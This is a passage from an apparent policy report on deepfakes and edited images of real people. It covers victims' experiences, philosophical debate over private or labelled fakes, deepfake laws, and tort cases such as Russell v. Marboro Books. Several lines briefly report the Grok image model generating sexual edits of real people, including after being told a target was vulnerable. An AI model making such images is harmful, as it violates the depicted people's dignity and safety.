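Both groups fear that the pictures will come back. Maya told McGlynn's team that it would never be possible to delete all the images of her, and Ashanti told Flynn's team that there was no guarantee hers were completely gone. Even deleting every copy of a fake wouldn't end the danger, because anyone with a photograph of the person could make another within minutes.

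These comparisons are weak because they rely on separate sets of interviews. Flynn and colleagues compared their 15 accounts with the published literature and did not ask the same questions of a group whose pictures were real. They list seven distinctive features of deepfake abuse, but only two, the burden of proving that the images are fake and the unsettling realism of the likeness, mainly concern what victims go through. The others concern how people make and spread the images or how companies might stop them.

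McGlynn and colleagues found that the form of the abuse did not determine how severe the harm was. This is weak evidence that fakes are as bad as real photographs, because only "a very small number" of their interviewees had experienced abuse involving altered images, and their example compares different relationships with the perpetrator.

The harms of real and synthetic images are clearly similar in kind, but nobody knows whether they are equal in degree. Umbach, Henry and Beard came closest to having the data to compare them. They asked which acts made up each person's most significant experience and what harm followed, but their paper reports the harms for all kinds of abuse together. Separating them would be hard, because 13.9% of all respondents reported at least two kinds, about six in ten of those who reported any. A single image can also be partly real and partly synthetic. Deon,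 a perpetrator in Flynn's study, had altered sexual pictures that were real to begin with. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the field, finds that researchers often count deepfakes together with other image-based abuse.

### What victims wanted

About 39% of the victims in Umbach, Henry and Beard's survey had reported the abuse to the police, an online safety agency or a website. Umbach and colleagues asked them why and allowed more than one reason.

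| Reason for reporting | Share of those who reported | Design it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the images taken down | 36.3% | Consent-based, if the depicted person can find and delete pictures |
| Punishing the perpetrator | 32.5% | User responsibility |
| Making the perpetrator face the legal system | 27.3% | User responsibility |
| Emotional support | 27.0% | None of the three |
| Identifying the perpetrator | 24.3% | User responsibility, if the company keeps records |
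| More information about options | 23.5% | None of the three |
| Recognition of the experience | 20.1% | Consent-based |

Removal was the most common reason, but Ashanti wanted to know that the image was "completely gone", an assurance a takedown can't provide. The controls in OpenAI's Sora came closer to providing it than a complaint form does, but they couldn't affect copies saved outside the app.

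Victims' wish for punishment is a reason to choose a user-responsibility design only if somebody enforces the rules. Flynn and colleagues chose Australia partly because its deepfake laws were relatively advanced, but their 2025 paper reports that none of the ten perpetrators had faced legal penalties. Three of the victims had tried to report the abuse to the police. Kim was advised to change her phone number, and the police told Talia to delete the photo.

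Recognition fits a consent rule best, because the depicted person only has to show that they didn't agree. Under a harm rule, somebody else decides whether the picture was bad enough, and several of the people Flynn's team interviewed doubted that their own experience was serious enough to count. Ashanti and Talia both compared it with physical violence, and Talia wondered whether a man who had never hit her was "really bad". The choice of rule makes little practical difference for sexual images, which the major developers already prohibit, but it could matter a great deal for edits that nobody has thought to prohibit.

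The table has no row for prevention, because by the time someone reports an image, it is too late to prevent it. Almost a third of the victims in the survey had told nobody, and Zara told her interviewer that she had wanted to avoid thinking about what had happened. Removal, punishment and recognition usually begin with a complaint, so they do little for people like her, who can be helped only by a system that refuses to make the picture. This is a strong argument against relying on user responsibility alone. It doesn't favor consent rules over harm rules or the reverse, because under either one a model would refuse to make a sexual image of someone who hadn't agreed to it.

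### Who is missing from the studies

The interviewees were all volunteers. The people hurt most may be especially keen to speak or unable to face an interview, so the interviews could make the harm look either worse or milder than it usually is. Flynn's team recruited through a company that invited people on its database. Thirty-three said they qualified and 25 took part, but nobody knows how many received an invitation.

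The survey's reliance on memory is a weakness. It covered anything that had happened since the age of 18, and the average respondent was 46, so some may have been recalling events from decades earlier. It can also be hard to separate the effect of a picture from the effects of everything else its maker did. Just under a third of McGlynn's interviewees had experienced image-based abuse alongside domestic abuse, which would have caused distress by itself.

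Studies of what victims report leave out people who never learn that an image of them exists. Surveys therefore undercount the images and probably overstate the average distress an image causes, since people aren't distressed by images they don't know about. These people can still lose a job or a friend because of an image without learning why.

There is almost no research on edits that aren't sexual. The surveys and interviews above asked about nude, sexual or otherwise intimate images, and none reports on edits such as a removed headscarf or a fake arrest. Brigham, Wei and colleagues' *Violation of my body* asked 315 Americans about imagined deepfakes of themselves and found strong opposition, especially to sexual ones. But people may not react to a real deepfake the way they predict.

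### What a designer can infer about severity

A developer can reasonably treat a sexual fake as seriously as a leaked intimate photograph. Some people suffer severe and lasting harm from fakes, and none of these studies shows that fakes are generally less harmful. Wrongly treating fakes as minor would hurt people like Taylor, while overestimating their harm would deny users pictures that few people would defend.

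The people around the victims made the difference in how severe the harm was, so it would be a mistake to grade severity by how much skin a picture shows. The army friend shrugged off his experience, whereas Riya came under pressure to give up her education. One of McGlynn's interviewees, Tia, feared that her experience had put her at risk of so-called honour-based violence. The developer can't see the people around a victim in the photograph. A headscarf edit could be dangerous for a woman in Tia's position even though it shows only hair, but any estimate of how often that happens would be a guess.

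Any estimate of the total harm done by Grok would also be a guess. The share of surveyed victims whose mental health had suffered, about a third, can't be applied to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 3 million pictures to count the people harmed. One person may appear in hundreds of pictures, many of the people depicted never find out, and some shared the picture themselves. The survey also asked people about their most significant experience, which is likely to have been worse than a typical one.

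Part of the evidence also applies to the fake arrest picture. Taylor had trouble with her manager because he believed a false picture, and an employer could just as easily believe a false picture of an arrest. The person shown would then have to prove that it never happened, as Stella feared having to do. But they would not feel sexually violated, and court records might make the denial easier. Without interviews with people shown in fake arrest pictures, a developer has no data on whether such a picture is more or less harmful than one of a colleague in a swimsuit.

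## Whether a labelled or private image can wrong the person shown

Suppose a man uses an image model to make a sexual picture of a colleague. He writes "AI-generated" across it and keeps it in a locked folder on his phone. Nobody else ever sees it, and she never finds out. People who agree that such pictures are usually wrong may still disagree about whether he has wronged her, because they have different views of what makes the pictures wrong.

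A label prevents the wrong if it lies in viewers believing something false about the person shown, and a locked folder prevents it if it lies in other people seeing the picture. But if it is wrong simply to use her likeness against her will, the maker wronged her as soon as he made the picture, even if he labelled it and kept it private.

### The comparison with private fantasy

The best-known version of this problem is what the philosopher Carl Öhman called "the pervert's dilemma" in 2020. In his example, which Kirkpatrick examines at length, one person turns another's public photographs into pornography. The technology guarantees that the person shown can never find out and that nobody can pass the result on. Öhman thinks most people would still say the maker did something wrong. Yet most people don't object to a private sexual fantasy about someone, and under these conditions it is hard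 to say what makes the picture worse.

One response is to accept that the hidden picture is harmless. Another is to condemn the fantasy too, which few people want to do. Öhman instead looks at the practice as a whole. On this view, one hidden picture is no worse than a fantasy, but the practice of making such pictures helps to degrade women as a group, and people can't ignore that when they judge a single case. *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (Benn, 2025) reports that in 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 99% of pornographic deepfakes put women's faces on the bodies of performers.

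Kirkpatrick replies that a rich, white, heterosexual man would also seem wronged by a hidden sexual picture of himself. Gender may explain why the practice is so serious, but not why each picture wrongs the person in it. Benn is sympathetic to arguments about harm to women as a group, but objects that they don't establish that the person shown has a grievance of her own.

These objections matter less to a developer than to a philosopher. A man deciding whether to make one picture can tell himself that it won't noticeably add to the oppression of women, but a developer sets a rule for everyone who asks and so has to judge the practice as a whole.

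Öhman's conditions also never fully hold in real life. Thieves steal phones, and photographs turn up on shared family tablets, whereas a fantasy can't leak this way. Someone who thinks only circulation is wrong can still object to making the picture because it exposes the colleague to a risk she never accepted, though this objection weakens as storage becomes safer.

The comparison with fantasy also leaves out the company. A fantasy involves only the person who has it, but someone who uses a commercial image model asks a company to produce the picture, and the company may keep a copy. This is more like commissioning a painter, who can refuse to paint a sexual portrait of the client's colleague without policing anyone's thoughts.

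### Using a likeness against someone's will

*The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) argues that whether a fake is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. An explicit warning can prevent deception, but it doesn't answer the person's objection. Because others know us by our faces, and our faces are part of how we know ourselves, de Ruiter thinks that realistically showing someone doing what they would refuse to do treats them as a mere means to somebody else's ends. De Ruiter says people have a right to digital self-representation, which protects them from realistic manipulations they would object to but doesn't let them dictate every way others represent them.

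This test is more lenient than the strict consent rule because users don't have to ask before making an edit the person wouldn't mind. But it requires them to predict what others would mind. Whoever smoothed Rhiannon Morgan's skin may sincerely have expected her to be pleased.

The hidden picture is also hard to explain on de Ruiter's account, much of which concerns the identity that people build up in their dealings with others. A picture that nobody sees doesn't change how anyone treats the colleague. De Ruiter says that a sexual fake would wrong its subject even if she were the only other person to see it, but doesn't discuss the case where she never sees it. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, whom Kirkpatrick also answers, argue that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, and that spreading deliberately false pictures of someone violates it. But they find it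 "not obvious" that a person who makes a sexual fake and guards it for private use does anything inherently wrong.

Benn reaches the firmer conclusion that a faked sexual picture of an identifiable person needs that person's consent, even if nobody but its maker sees it. The argument starts from ordinary photographs. If a couple have sex in a rented flat with a hidden camera, they have consented to the sex but not to the recording, so making a sexual picture of someone needs its own consent. Benn then argues that editing can't remove this requirement, because there is no sharp line between a photograph and a doctored image. Victorian studios slimmed their sitters' waists and removed freckles, and a phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture.

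Unlike a fake, however, the hidden camera exposes what the couple really did. Benn accepts that a fake doesn't intrude on anyone's private life, but replies that losing privacy is wrong only when the person hasn't agreed to it, so the issue is consent. His reply shows that taking away someone's privacy without consent is wrong, but not that a lack of consent is enough to make something wrong when the person has lost no privacy.

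Kirkpatrick argues that using someone's likeness can wrong them even if the result shows nothing false or private. Suppose someone films a body double repeating an adult film actor's real scene, frame by frame, and then gives the double the actor's face. The result shows nothing false about the actor and nothing the public couldn't already see. Kirkpatrick thinks the maker has still wronged the actor, just as a creditor would wrong a debtor by forging their signature on a cheque for exactly the sum owed, because only the debtor had the authority to sign. Kirkpatrick argues that people likewise have an interest in being the only source of what they appear to do. On this view, adding a watermark doesn't undo the wrong, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

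The comparison with forgery is weaker for a picture that was labelled from the start. A forger normally wants the bank to accept the cheque, so someone who prints an imitation cheque with "specimen" across it has arguably forged nothing. The picture in the locked folder looks more like the specimen. Kirkpatrick would answer that the wrong lies in using the person's features to generate the performance, whatever anybody believes about the result, but the other side disputes that claim.

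Kirkpatrick also has to avoid condemning uses of a person's image that don't seem to wrong anyone. People take strangers' photographs to the hairdresser, paint celebrities from publicity shots and draw politicians in embarrassing poses, all without permission. Kirkpatrick distinguishes these cases from deepfakes by arguing that a painter interprets the subject through the painter's own skill, while a deepfake system uses the person's biometric data as raw material for a new performance.

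Image models make this distinction hard to apply. If a user uploads a photograph of a politician and asks for a cartoon of him as a clown, the software has to process his face much as it would to make a deepfake. But the result resembles ordinary satire, because it isn't presented as something the politician did. A developer who adopted Kirkpatrick's view would have to judge an image by the result rather than the process, or the model could hardly draw anyone.

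Kirkpatrick concedes that the argument over private fakes ends in an "intuition stalemate", and offers the theory to people who already think such pictures are wrong.

### What a label can cure

Labelling an image as fake doesn't always prevent false beliefs. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a fake video of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. His mouth was visibly out of sync with the rest of his face, and the closing line said the video was fake. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) reports that some people who commented on the party's Facebook page apparently hadn't realised this. A caption on a still picture is easier to remove, because anyone can crop it out, and an invisible watermark informs only viewers who check for it.

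Rini and Cohen argue that a fake can injure someone even if it fools nobody. One such injury is wrongly forcing a person to say something they didn't want to say, which they call illocutionary harm. They retell a story, probably untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson orders an aide to spread an absurd sexual rumour about a rival. The aide objects that nobody will believe it. Johnson knows that, but wants to make the rival deny it.

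A fake picture of a former partner under arrest could have the same effect on a smaller scale. Even if it is clearly labelled, friends may ask him whether it is based on something true. If he was once arrested and has kept it to himself, he now has to lie or tell them. Rini and Cohen describe a similar problem for public figures, when a fake speech happens to express an opinion they hold but had chosen not to voice.

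Keeping the picture private would prevent this harm, since the person shown wouldn't have to deny a picture that others haven't seen. It wouldn't obviously prevent what Rini and Cohen call virtual domination, in which someone treats a real woman's image as a toy to pose as he likes. That doesn't seem to require anyone else to see the image or anyone to believe it is real.

Survey respondents also distinguish between sexual and other fakes. For *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace asked a representative sample of Americans about deepfake videos made without the subject's consent. Labelling a video as fictional made it seem substantially less wrong to respondents if it wasn't pornographic, but didn't make a pornographic video seem any less wrong.

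The survey by Brigham and colleagues also varied who made the imagined fake and what happened to it. Respondents opposed sharing a fake even more than making one. Fontana and colleagues note in a summary of the study that answers also depended on respondents' gender, relationship to the creator and views on sexual consent.

These results count against the idea that sexual fakes are wrong only because they deceive people. They also suggest that most people think a sexual fake is wrong even if it is never shared, and worse if it is. But surveys can't settle whether most people are right. They are also a poor test of Öhman's example, because someone who imagines a secret fake of herself has to imagine knowing about it, and may be reacting to that knowledge.

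### Laws that punish the picture itself

American laws on sexual fakes mostly use the language of deception, prohibiting "digital forgeries", "false" images, or pictures "indistinguishable" from authentic recordings. But according to *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (Sobel, 2026), the typical law also covers pictures that a reasonable viewer could easily tell from a recording. Sobel argues that these laws really forbid certain outrageous depictions as such, and are right to, because pornographic fakes cause harm whether or not they convey anything false.

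If Sobel is right, the laws against sexual fakes have a constitutional problem. Sobel shares Mei's doubt that the reasons for restricting leaked photographs extend to fakes, which depict events without recording them. American courts are suspicious of laws that forbid expression because it is outrageous, and Sobel groups these laws with bans on flag burning. Sobel says judges have avoided this problem in other cases by treating fictional pictures as factual records. That is hard to do when the picture is labelled as fake.

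If a legislature exempted labelled pictures, anyone could avoid liability by adding a caption to a humiliating image. Mohlin (2025), in the Wake Forest Law Review, rejects disclaimers as a defence and wants the law to define these images by the finished picture. Civil claims for false light require a falsehood, so they fit labelled pictures badly.

Some laws also apply even if nobody shares the picture. At least 26 American states penalised creating or distributing sexual deepfakes, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work. England and Wales had already banned sharing such images. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also makes it a crime to intentionally create a realistic intimate image of another adult who doesn't consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that they do. It is also a crime to ask someone else to create one. Prosecutors don't have to show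 that the maker wanted to cause distress or planned to share the picture. The offences have been in force since February 2026.

The offence covers only images that look like a photograph or film, which excludes an obvious cartoon but presumably not a realistic picture with a small watermark in the corner. The man with the locked folder would therefore be committing a crime in London, whether or not he wronged his colleague.

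McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) argued for such an offence in a briefing before the Act passed. They call creating a sexual deepfake a violation of sexual autonomy and say that for many victims it "feels like an assault". They also argue that because these pictures are so easy to make, all women and girls live under the threat of becoming a target.

The first argument relies on the feelings of people who found out, so it can't show on its own that a picture wrongs someone who never finds out. The argument about fear doesn't depend on discovery, because women can reasonably fear the practice without knowing about any particular picture, and a law that made it rarer would give them less to fear. Someone who accepts Öhman's view of the hidden picture could still support the offence for this reason.

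*Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws*, a criminologist's article published by the Canadian privacy group FIPA, makes the case against. It describes deepfakes partly as a way of exploring fantasies that people are unlikely to fulfil, much like Photoshop collages. It quotes the clinical psychologist David J. Ley, who thinks that more of these cases come from "loss, shame, hope, and fantasy" than from misogyny and anger. That would be a good reason to sentence some offenders lightly or offer them help instead of prison, but the colleague would object to the picture equally whether the man made it out of loneliness or spite.

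A ban on creation is hard to enforce against a careful offender, because the police have nothing to investigate until the picture gets out or they find it while searching his phone for another reason. The ban may help more once a picture has circulated, since prosecutors can charge the person who made it even if they can't prove who posted it. It also gives developers a clear reason to refuse requests for such pictures.

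### What a model can know when it makes the picture

A user can promise to label a picture and keep it to himself, but an image model can't check either promise when it generates the picture. The developer can print a visible label on the picture, embed a watermark, or design an app that displays pictures without letting users save them. A user can still photograph the screen and crop out the label.

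For sexual pictures, a developer therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute over private fakes. The model should refuse if using the colleague's likeness is wrong in itself, and also if the wrong comes only from circulating the picture, because the model can't prevent that. A label would be enough only if deception were the whole problem, and the survey evidence and Rini and Cohen's examples both suggest it isn't. Refusing also does little harm to the user, who can still imagine the scene without the picture.

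A label is more useful for the fake arrest, where much of the damage comes from an employer or a landlord believing the picture. Large lettering across the former partner would be difficult to remove neatly, and friends could still share the picture as a joke. It would annoy a film-maker who needed a clean copy for a poster, and it wouldn't stop the former partner's friends from asking him about the picture. A developer who cared only about deception might allow the edit with the lettering, while one who put more weight on the person's wishes would refuse it unless the former partner had agreed.

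The accounts differ most over private edits that aren't sexual, such as removing a woman's headscarf to see what her hair might look like. The edit need not deceive anyone, and if the picture stays on the user's phone she may never have to deal with it, though it could endanger her if other people saw it. De Ruiter's question, whether the person would object, is easier to answer here than for most edits. If a woman covers her hair in every picture she has posted, the user has good reason to think she would object.

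## What tort law says about altered photographs

American courts have heard complaints from unwilling subjects of photographs for more than a century. Most sued in tort, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim money or a court order. The relevant torts are called dignitary torts because they mainly injure a person's standing, privacy or self-respect rather than their body or property.

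### From a flour advertisement to four privacy torts

Before 1890, someone who objected to a picture of themselves usually could sue only over a contract or a property right. In the English case Pollard v. Photographic Co., a woman paid for a portrait, and the photographer sold copies to a stationer who used them as Christmas cards. The court stopped him because accepting her order implied a promise not to use the negative for anything else. During the hearing, the court asked about a photographer who had taken the likeness "on the sly", and counsel answered that nothing would then support a contract. People whose pictures are uploaded to an image model by a stranger also have no contract with that stranger.

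In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the lawyers Warren and Brandeis argued that the law should protect people's "inviolate personality" directly, much as it protects them from being beaten, rather than through the fiction that the injury was to their property.

In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902), New York's highest court refused, by four votes to three, to recognise a right of privacy. A flour company had printed about 25,000 advertisements with a portrait of Abigail Roberson, a minor, under the words "Flour of the Family". People who recognised her jeered, and her complaint said that nervous shock had put her in bed. Chief Judge Parker observed that the picture was a good likeness and that she hadn't called it a libel. He feared that a right of privacy would lead to lawsuits "bordering upon the absurd", because judges would have to extend it from pictures to remarks about someone's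 looks. But he added that the legislature could forbid advertisers to use people's pictures without consent.

In 1903, the New York legislature passed a law that still lets New Yorkers sue anyone who uses their "name, portrait or picture" for advertising or trade without their written consent. They don't have to show that the picture was false or offensive, but the law applies only to commercial uses.

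The Supreme Court of Georgia went further in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), allowing Paolo Pavesich to sue for invasion of privacy although no statute gave him that right. *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort* (Allen, 2012) recounts that a photographer gave the negative of Pavesich's portrait to an insurance agent without telling him, and the agent used it in a newspaper advertisement that presented him as a satisfied customer. Pavesich had never bought a policy. The court also let him sue for libel, because friends who knew this might think he had lied for money. It compared a man whose face an advertiser uses against his will to a slave.

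Other states followed at different speeds. In 1960 William Prosser, a leading scholar of tort law, sorted the decisions into four privacy torts, and most American courts have used his scheme since.

### What each claim requires

The table shows Prosser's four torts and two older or broader claims that people often add to them. Details vary from state to state.

| Claim | What the person must show | Falsehood? | Audience? | Commercial use? | Damage? |
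|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Someone deliberately intruded on their private space or affairs in a highly offensive way | No | No | No | Distress is enough |
| Disclosure of private facts | Someone publicised true private information that is highly offensive to reveal and of no legitimate public concern | No | The public, or many people | No | Distress is enough |
| False light | Someone publicised a highly offensive false impression of them, knowingly or recklessly | Yes | The public, or many people | No | Distress is enough |
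| Appropriation | Someone used their name or likeness for that person's own benefit | No | Usually | Yes in New York, no in Colorado | Varies; Colorado requires some |
| Defamation | Someone made a false statement that harms their reputation, and was at least careless about the truth | Yes | One other person is enough | No | Usually, though courts sometimes presume it |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Someone behaved outrageously, intending severe distress or ignoring the risk of it | No | No | No | Severe distress |

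Osorio's survey of American law lists seven states that have rejected false light claims, including Florida, New York and Texas. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Texas high court refuses to recognize claim for false light invasion* (1994), the Texas Supreme Court did so by five votes to four because the majority thought the claim would add little to defamation and would discourage lawful speech.

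### Where an edited picture falls between the claims

Of the six requests at the start of this report, tort law handles the fake arrest best. A realistic picture of the former partner in handcuffs falsely implies that the police arrested him. That damages his reputation, so he could sue for defamation even if the user sent the picture only to his landlord. A false light claim would be harder to win because one email doesn't count as publicity. If the user had clearly labelled the picture as fake, the landlord would have had no false statement to believe, and the former partner would probably have to prove outrageous conduct and severe distress.

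The colleague in a swimsuit has a much weaker case. She can't easily claim disclosure of private facts, because the body in the picture is generated and reveals nothing about hers. The user didn't intrude on her privacy in the usual legal sense if he started from a photograph she had shared. He isn't using the picture to advertise anything. A jury might not think that a swimsuit harms anyone's reputation, or that one picture in an office chat is outrageous enough for the last claim in the table. Each obstacle is reasonable in its own setting, but together they could leave her without a remedy for something most people would recognise as mistreatment.

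The woman whose headscarf the user edited out has the same problem. If someone had secretly photographed her at home with her hair uncovered, she could sue for intrusion, and for disclosure if the photographer published the picture. But the edited picture shows hair the model generated rather than her own. Her best claim is false light, since viewers would wrongly think she had let someone photograph her uncovered, but that claim requires the picture to reach a wide audience, and some states don't recognise it.

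None of the six claims is likely to apply to the other three requests. The erased stranger doesn't appear in the result. The clown drawing makes no factual statement that anyone could prove false. Claims for injured dignity generally end when a person dies, though some states let heirs control commercial uses. In *Schuyler v. Curtis*, which Parker discusses in *Roberson*, a relative tried to block a statue of a dead woman and lost. So a grandson could restore the portrait without worrying about a privacy suit from his aunts.

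### A release that covered everything except the change

The leading case on consent and altered photographs is *Russell v. Books*, a 1959 ruling by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. Lawyers usually cite it as *Russell v. Marboro Books*. The ruling gives Mary Jane Russell's account of what happened. In December 1954 the fashion photographer Richard Avedon photographed her for a bookshop chain's advertisement aimed at "People Who Take Their Reading Seriously". She and a male model lay in adjoining beds, each reading an educational book. She earned $80 for two hours' work. She also signed a printed form that "irrevocably" allowed Avedon, advertisers, customers and their successors "unrestricted use" of her picture in advertising, and gave up any right to inspect the results.

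The bookseller later sold the negative for $200 to Springs, a bedsheet maker known for risqué advertising. Springs retouched it so that Russell appeared beside an elderly man reading a book with a vulgar reputation, and invited magazine readers to send in captions. Russell said the advertisement made her look like a call girl waiting for a customer.

Justice Matthew Levy rejected much of her case. Russell claimed that everyone involved had agreed to use the picture only for the bookshops, and that this was customary in the trade. Levy held that neither a spoken promise nor a custom could contradict such a clear written form. Springs could have used the original photograph to sell sheets, even if she disliked its other advertisements.

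But Levy did not extend the release to the altered picture. If someone changes a picture enough "in situation, emphasis, background or context", he wrote, it is no longer the same portrait, and the old consent doesn't apply. He also held that a general release does not cover libel. Springs had argued that nobody would confuse a model with the part she was playing. Levy answered that actors who play degrading roles have agreed to them, and Russell denied agreeing to hers.

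The judge was ruling on motions to dismiss, so he assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true and left a jury to decide whether Springs had changed the picture too much. He also thought the bookseller might be liable if it had sold the negative knowing what Springs intended, which is relevant to the later suits against AI developers.

People can agree to alterations in advance if the wording is broad enough. In another case Levy discusses, a magazine retouched a model to make her look bald. Her release had allowed "distorted" pictures, and the appeal court thought she might have agreed to this kind of retouching. A professional who wants to limit what an advertiser does with an image model therefore needs to put those limits in the contract.

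Levy's test suits an image editor fairly well because it compares two pictures, which software can do. Russell's photograph would have remained the same portrait if it had only been brightened, but giving her a new companion and a new book made it a different one. A developer could treat consent to appear in a photograph as covering minor corrections, and ask for new consent before changing what a person seems to be doing, wearing or taking part in. But the test doesn't measure how much a change matters to the person. Smoothing Rhiannon Morgan's skin altered only a small part of a workplace photograph, so the edited version might well have counted as the same portrait.

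Two women have recently made complaints that resemble Russell's. *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company's Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post* (Casady, 2026) reports that Molly Tranchin, an influencer, had been a paid ambassador for the underwear company EBY since May 2024. In a complaint filed on 9 June 2026, she alleges that EBY replaced the material she had supplied with an AI-altered video that appeared to show her breasts through a sheer bra, and posted it. The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to "Alter" Influencer Content?* (2026) reports that EBY could post directly through her Instagram account, so her followers would have thought she had published the video herself. The OECD's *Model Sues Fashion Brand Over Unauthorized AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a suit by the model Francheska Pujols, who alleges that Rainbow Shops used AI to put her in suggestive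 poses after her contract had ended.

If Tranchin's allegations are true, she agreed to advertise underwear but not to this picture, much as Russell agreed to lie in a bed but not beside that man. Tranchin's claims include defamation and breach of contract, but unlike Russell, she is also suing under a California law on sexual deepfakes, so she doesn't have to fit her whole complaint into torts that judges developed for real photographs.

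### An unaltered photograph in the wrong magazine

An unaltered picture can injure someone. Jeannie Braun worked at Aquarena Springs, an amusement park in Texas, where she treaded water and held out a bottle of milk for Ralph, the Diving Pig. She had let the park use photographs of her in its publicity, provided they were "in good taste and without embarrassment to me and my family".

In 1977 an editor at Chic, a pornographic magazine, asked the park for pictures of the act. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Braun v. Flynt* (1984), he testified that he had described Chic as a men's magazine with fashion, travel and humour, while the park's public relations director remembered him calling it a fashion magazine with the same readers as Redbook or McCall's. Chic printed the photograph among sexual cartoons and stories, with a harmless caption about the pig. Braun found out when a stranger in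 a grocery shop told her he recognised her. She testified that she "felt like crawling in a hole and never coming out".

A jury awarded Braun $95,000: $30,000 for defamation and $65,000 for invasion of privacy. It found that *Chic* had no valid consent and had created a false impression of her. The magazine wanted jurors to see only the material about Braun, but the appeal judges agreed with the trial court that they should see the whole issue. Halliwell (1986) explains in *Defamation and Invasion of Privacy* that the judges thought an ordinary reader could form a low opinion of a woman whose picture appeared in such a magazine. The judges also held that the jury had compensated her twice for the same humiliation, and let her choose between the privacy award alone and a new trial on damages. Because Texas later rejected false light claims, someone in her position there would now probably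 have to rely on defamation.

A safety check on the photograph in Braun's case would have found only a woman feeding a pig, because the objectionable material was on the surrounding pages, which an image model doesn't see. The case also suggests that a developer who asks users to confirm consent should ask about the intended setting as well as the edit. The answer wouldn't prove consent, but the question would make clear to an honest user that permission to put a colleague's photograph in the staff newsletter doesn't cover a dating site.

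The Fifth Circuit also ruled on forged consent in *Wood v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1984). Someone had stolen a nude photograph of LaJuan Wood and sent it to Hustler with a forged consent form, and the court held that Hustler had invaded her privacy by printing it. Hustler had a form that purported to come from Wood, whereas a developer that only has users tick a box to confirm consent has nothing that even appears to come from the person depicted.

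### An engagement photograph in an election

Brian Edwards and Thomas Privitere, a couple from New Jersey, hired their friend Kristina Hill to take their engagement photographs. With her permission, they posted one on their blog that showed them kissing in front of the Brooklyn Bridge. Two years later, Public Advocate of the United States, a group opposed to same-sex marriage, used the photograph to attack candidates in Colorado. The group cut the couple out, put them in front of snowy pine trees, and asked in a caption whether this was a state senator's idea of "Family Values". About 3,000 people in Colorado received that version. About 4,400 received another, which attacked a different candidate and showed the couple in front of clouds.

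The couple sued for appropriation and lost. In *Hill et al v. Public Advocate of the United States* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado held that the First Amendment protected the mailers. Judge Wiley Daniel reasoned that the mailers didn't propose a sale, even if they might bring in donations, and that same-sex marriage was a matter of public concern. Edwards and Privitere pointed out that they had nothing to do with who won an election in Colorado. Daniel replied that they were "splitting hairs" because the public issue was same-sex marriage, not the election.

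Hill's copyright claim survived, however, because the judge refused to accept at that stage that the group had made fair use of her photograph. She could therefore continue her case, although the two men in the photograph could not continue theirs. This is a strange result, since the mailers mocked the couple and not Hill. It also means that people are sometimes better protected if they took the picture themselves, as with a selfie, even though who took it has no bearing on how badly someone has used their face.

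The case is difficult for all three designs. A list of forbidden harms that covered only sex, violence and false events would allow the edit, since the couple really had kissed and only the scenery changed. A strict consent rule would stop it, but an exception for political speech might let it through. User responsibility gave the couple no remedy on this claim. The judge's reasoning protects the political argument, but the group could have made the same argument with hired models. A developer that isn't bound by the First Amendment can take that into account, and could treat the use of identifiable private people as props in someone else's campaign as a reason to refuse.

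### Whose sense of offence counts

Three of Prosser's four torts require something "highly offensive to a reasonable person", a standard that does not protect unusual sensitivities. Otherwise people could sue over any picture that upset them, however ordinary it seemed to everyone else. Parker had this worry in *Roberson*, where he remarked that others would have taken the advertisement as a compliment to their beauty.

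That remark shows what can go wrong with the standard. A jury might likewise think the edit to Morgan's workplace photograph flattered her, and miss why it hurt. Jurors who have never worn a headscarf may see nothing offensive in a picture of a woman's hair. Defamation law partly avoids this problem, because many courts ask only whether a substantial and respectable group would think less of the person. A woman's religious community could be such a group.

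Conduct that would otherwise be merely unkind can also become outrageous in law if the wrongdoer knows that the target is especially vulnerable. The Reuters reporters often warned Grok that the target was vulnerable.

The reasonable-person test is also harder for a developer to apply than for a jury. Jurors come from one district and apply the standards they know, while a popular image editor serves people in Texas, Indonesia and Denmark. A single list of offensive edits would impose one community's standards on the rest. Asking the person depicted would avoid this.

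### Whether the claims share one principle

Abraham and White (2019), in *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts*, doubt that these torts all protect the same thing, so a developer may not be able to build a rule around a single protected interest. Judges rarely explain what they mean by dignity, and the common law develops "cause-of-action by cause-of-action", each with its own requirements. Abraham and White also distinguish dignity as rank, which some people have more of than others, from dignity as the equal worth of everyone. Defamation has traditionally seemed more to protect rank. Russell, for example, stressed her high professional standing.

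Gregory Keating, reviewing the article for Jotwell, isn't convinced that the common law's case-by-case method is the cause. Nineteenth-century courts worked that way too, and still turned negligence into a general principle of responsibility for accidents. He finds the article's historical explanation more persuasive. The Supreme Court began to subject defamation to the First Amendment in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), and similar limits on related claims stopped judges from developing them. Hill's case fits that explanation, since Daniel never had to decide how badly the mailers had treated the couple.

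Statutes now cover some of the harms that dignitary torts once handled. *A Missing Piece of the Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (2019) points out that certain dignitary claims moved into laws against discrimination by businesses open to the public. The same seems to be happening with sexual deepfakes. Statutes like the one Tranchin relies on cover these pictures, which the older torts cover only by chance.

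Under all six claims, people who agreed to what happened usually can't sue over it. But lack of consent is seldom enough to win, because the person must normally also show a lie, an intrusion, an outrage or another listed injury. American tort law is therefore closer to a harm-based design with consent as a defence than to a rule that users must always ask first. The main exception is New York's advertising statute, which covers a setting where asking is easy and the user expects to make money from the picture. The commercial right in one's identity grew from the same idea.

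### Judgment after publication

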